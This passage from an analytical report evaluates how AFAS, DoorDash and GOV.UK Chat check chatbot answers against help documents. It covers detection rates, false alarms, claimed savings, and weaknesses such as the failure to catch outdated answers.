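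Such a check would have stopped the email, but it could not have given the right answer. The true cause was a fault the company was still investigating, so no help page could have explained it. The useful response would have been to pass the question to a person, who might also have noticed that many customers were reporting the same problem.

### The AFAS support desk

Evidence about checkers, as opposed to assistants, has to come from operators. The most detailed account is Lassche and colleagues' study of the Dutch software company AFAS, where support staff read the chatbot's answers before customers do. The researchers first analysed about 500 answers that staff had accepted or rejected, with a short reason for each rejection. One of them also spent a day with a support employee who had 12 years' experience. The reasons for rejection were that an answer was untrue, unrelated to the question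 or incomplete. The checker tests only whether an answer is true, because the researchers judged that an untrue answer does more harm than an incomplete one.

Staff then rated answers for truthfulness from 1 (very untrue) to 5 (very true). The researchers used 79 of the rated answers to design the checker and 154 later ones to test it. The checker combines seven simple measures, such as whether pairs of words that appear close together in the answer also do so in the help documents. The researchers decided against using a language model as the judge because of the cost, the delay and inconsistent scores.

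Two of the measures can each determine the score alone. If the answer names a menu item, button or setting that doesn't appear in the retrieved documents, it gets a 1. If it contains step-by-step instructions that nearly match those in a document, it gets a 5. The checker scores only yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions, which made up 58% of the design set.

The table compares the scores with the staff ratings. The second column counts all the test answers, but the percentages cover only those the checker scored.

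| Staff rating | Test answers | Scored below 3 | Scored above 3 | Given the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very untrue) | 32 | 64% | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 5 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 19 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 (very true) | 82 | 21% | 79% | 26% |

In the study's main result, the checker identified 55% of the very untrue answers by giving them a score of 1. That score comes from a single rule, which searches for menu items and buttons that the documents do not contain. The same rule gave 12% of the very true answers a score of 1, often because it failed to recognise a name in running text. The other measures added little to the detection of very untrue answers. Counting every score below 3 raises the share detected only to 64%, and it raises false alarms to 21%.

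The sample is small. The published percentages for the very untrue answers match only 6 of 11 or 12 of 22. Even with 22 answers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. Staff also chose which answers to rate, so the sample may contain a larger share of striking successes and failures than ordinary traffic.

The last column matters most for the company's plan to send top-scoring answers without review. If its rates held for all 154 test answers, about 39 would get the top score and roughly 6 of those would be very untrue, or about one automatic reply in seven. That seems high for a company that now reviews every answer before sending it.

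Lassche and colleagues estimate that the checker could save about 15,000 hours a year. About half of the company's almost 112,000 yearly inquiries are of the two types the checker scores. 26% of those is about 14,600 inquiries, which roughly matches the estimate if each automatic reply saves an hour and the chatbot answers every such question truthfully. In the test, staff rated only 53% of the answers very true, which would reduce the saving to less than 8,000 hours.

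The checker compares each answer with the documents the chatbot retrieved, so an answer based on an outdated help page would pass. The researchers acknowledge this. AFAS partly makes up for it by passing staff feedback on bad answers to the team that writes the help pages, since some errors begin there. An employee who rejects an answer can therefore expose an outdated page, but only if employees keep reading the answers, which is work AFAS wants to reduce.

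AFAS has built the checker into its system and is testing whether some answers can go out directly. The study measured performance on stored answers, not in live use, and AFAS employs two of its three authors. But they published their method, code and false alarms, which is more than the other operators here have published. *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026), a university news article, gives the saving as "up to 15,000 working hours" and omits the error rates.

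### DoorDash's two-layer guardrail

DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses a chatbot to answer couriers' questions. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* that outdated or incorrect information about the company in the models' training data often causes wrong answers. The chatbot therefore answers from help articles, and a guardrail compares each reply with those articles.

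The first layer of DoorDash's system measures how similar the reply is to segments of the article. If they are similar enough, the reply goes to the courier. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the article supports the reply and whether the reply fits the conversation and complies with company policy. DoorDash chose this order because running a more sophisticated check on every reply was too slow and too expensive. When a reply fails, the system can try again or transfer the courier to a human agent.

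The design suits replies that stray from the article's content. But similarity scores barely change when only a number differs, as with the 30-day and 60-day return periods, so an outdated reply would probably pass the first layer and never reach the language model.

Jia and colleagues report that the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%. They don't explain how they counted either, over what period, or against what baseline. They also give no false alarm rate, which matters because a guardrail that sent nine in ten replies to human agents at random would also cut hallucinations by about 90%. The company says the chatbot helps thousands of couriers a day without a human, so the guardrail can't be blocking nearly everything.

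Other parts of the system may be as valuable as the guardrail. People review a random sample of transcripts, and the company compares their judgements with the automatic ones. Each prompt change triggers stored tests, and a failed test blocks the change. DoorDash wrote in a later post that its old decision trees were easier to test because every edit had a predictable effect, whereas language models can respond differently each time.

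### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published more figures than DoorDash, though not about its checks. GOV.UK Chat uses the guidance on the government's website to answer questions. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced the assistant's release to users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes several defences against outdated answers. The system filters pages by their metadata before the search, to favour authoritative and current ones, then re-ranks the results to give more weight to current material. One guardrail blocks unsuitable questions, and another validates each answer before the user sees it. Live monitoring flags possible quality problems for people to review. The service runs on Bedrock, the Amazon platform that offers the solver checks, but the team describes its own guardrails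 and does not mention the solver. Amazon's figures for the solver come from its benchmark, so they don't show how it performs on customers' traffic either.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. The share of accurate answers rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Subject experts and automatic tools marked the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the remaining 10% answered only part of the question, so the share that contradict the guidance should be below 10%. The team doesn't report that share, or how many answers were out of date.

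The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If a blocked answer counts as no answer, the guardrails blocked correct answers to at most about 12% of these questions. The real figure is probably lower, because the team also prefers no answer to a misleading one where the published guidance is limited. Missed errors can't be bounded in the same way, because the team has not published how many wrong answers the second guardrail stops or lets through.

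In the pilots with real users, an answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. Showing the first words while the model was still writing also tested well, but the team would have to redesign some guardrails to allow it.

Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports, citing *The Times*, that tax expert Dan Neidle received misleading answers about the income limits for tax-free childcare and about capital gains tax. The article does not establish whether the answers were stale, invented or misapplied. Two bad answers are compatible with 90% accuracy, but that figure is an average over all topics. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, and its thresholds change often, so a separate accuracy figure for recently amended guidance would measure staleness better than the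 average does.
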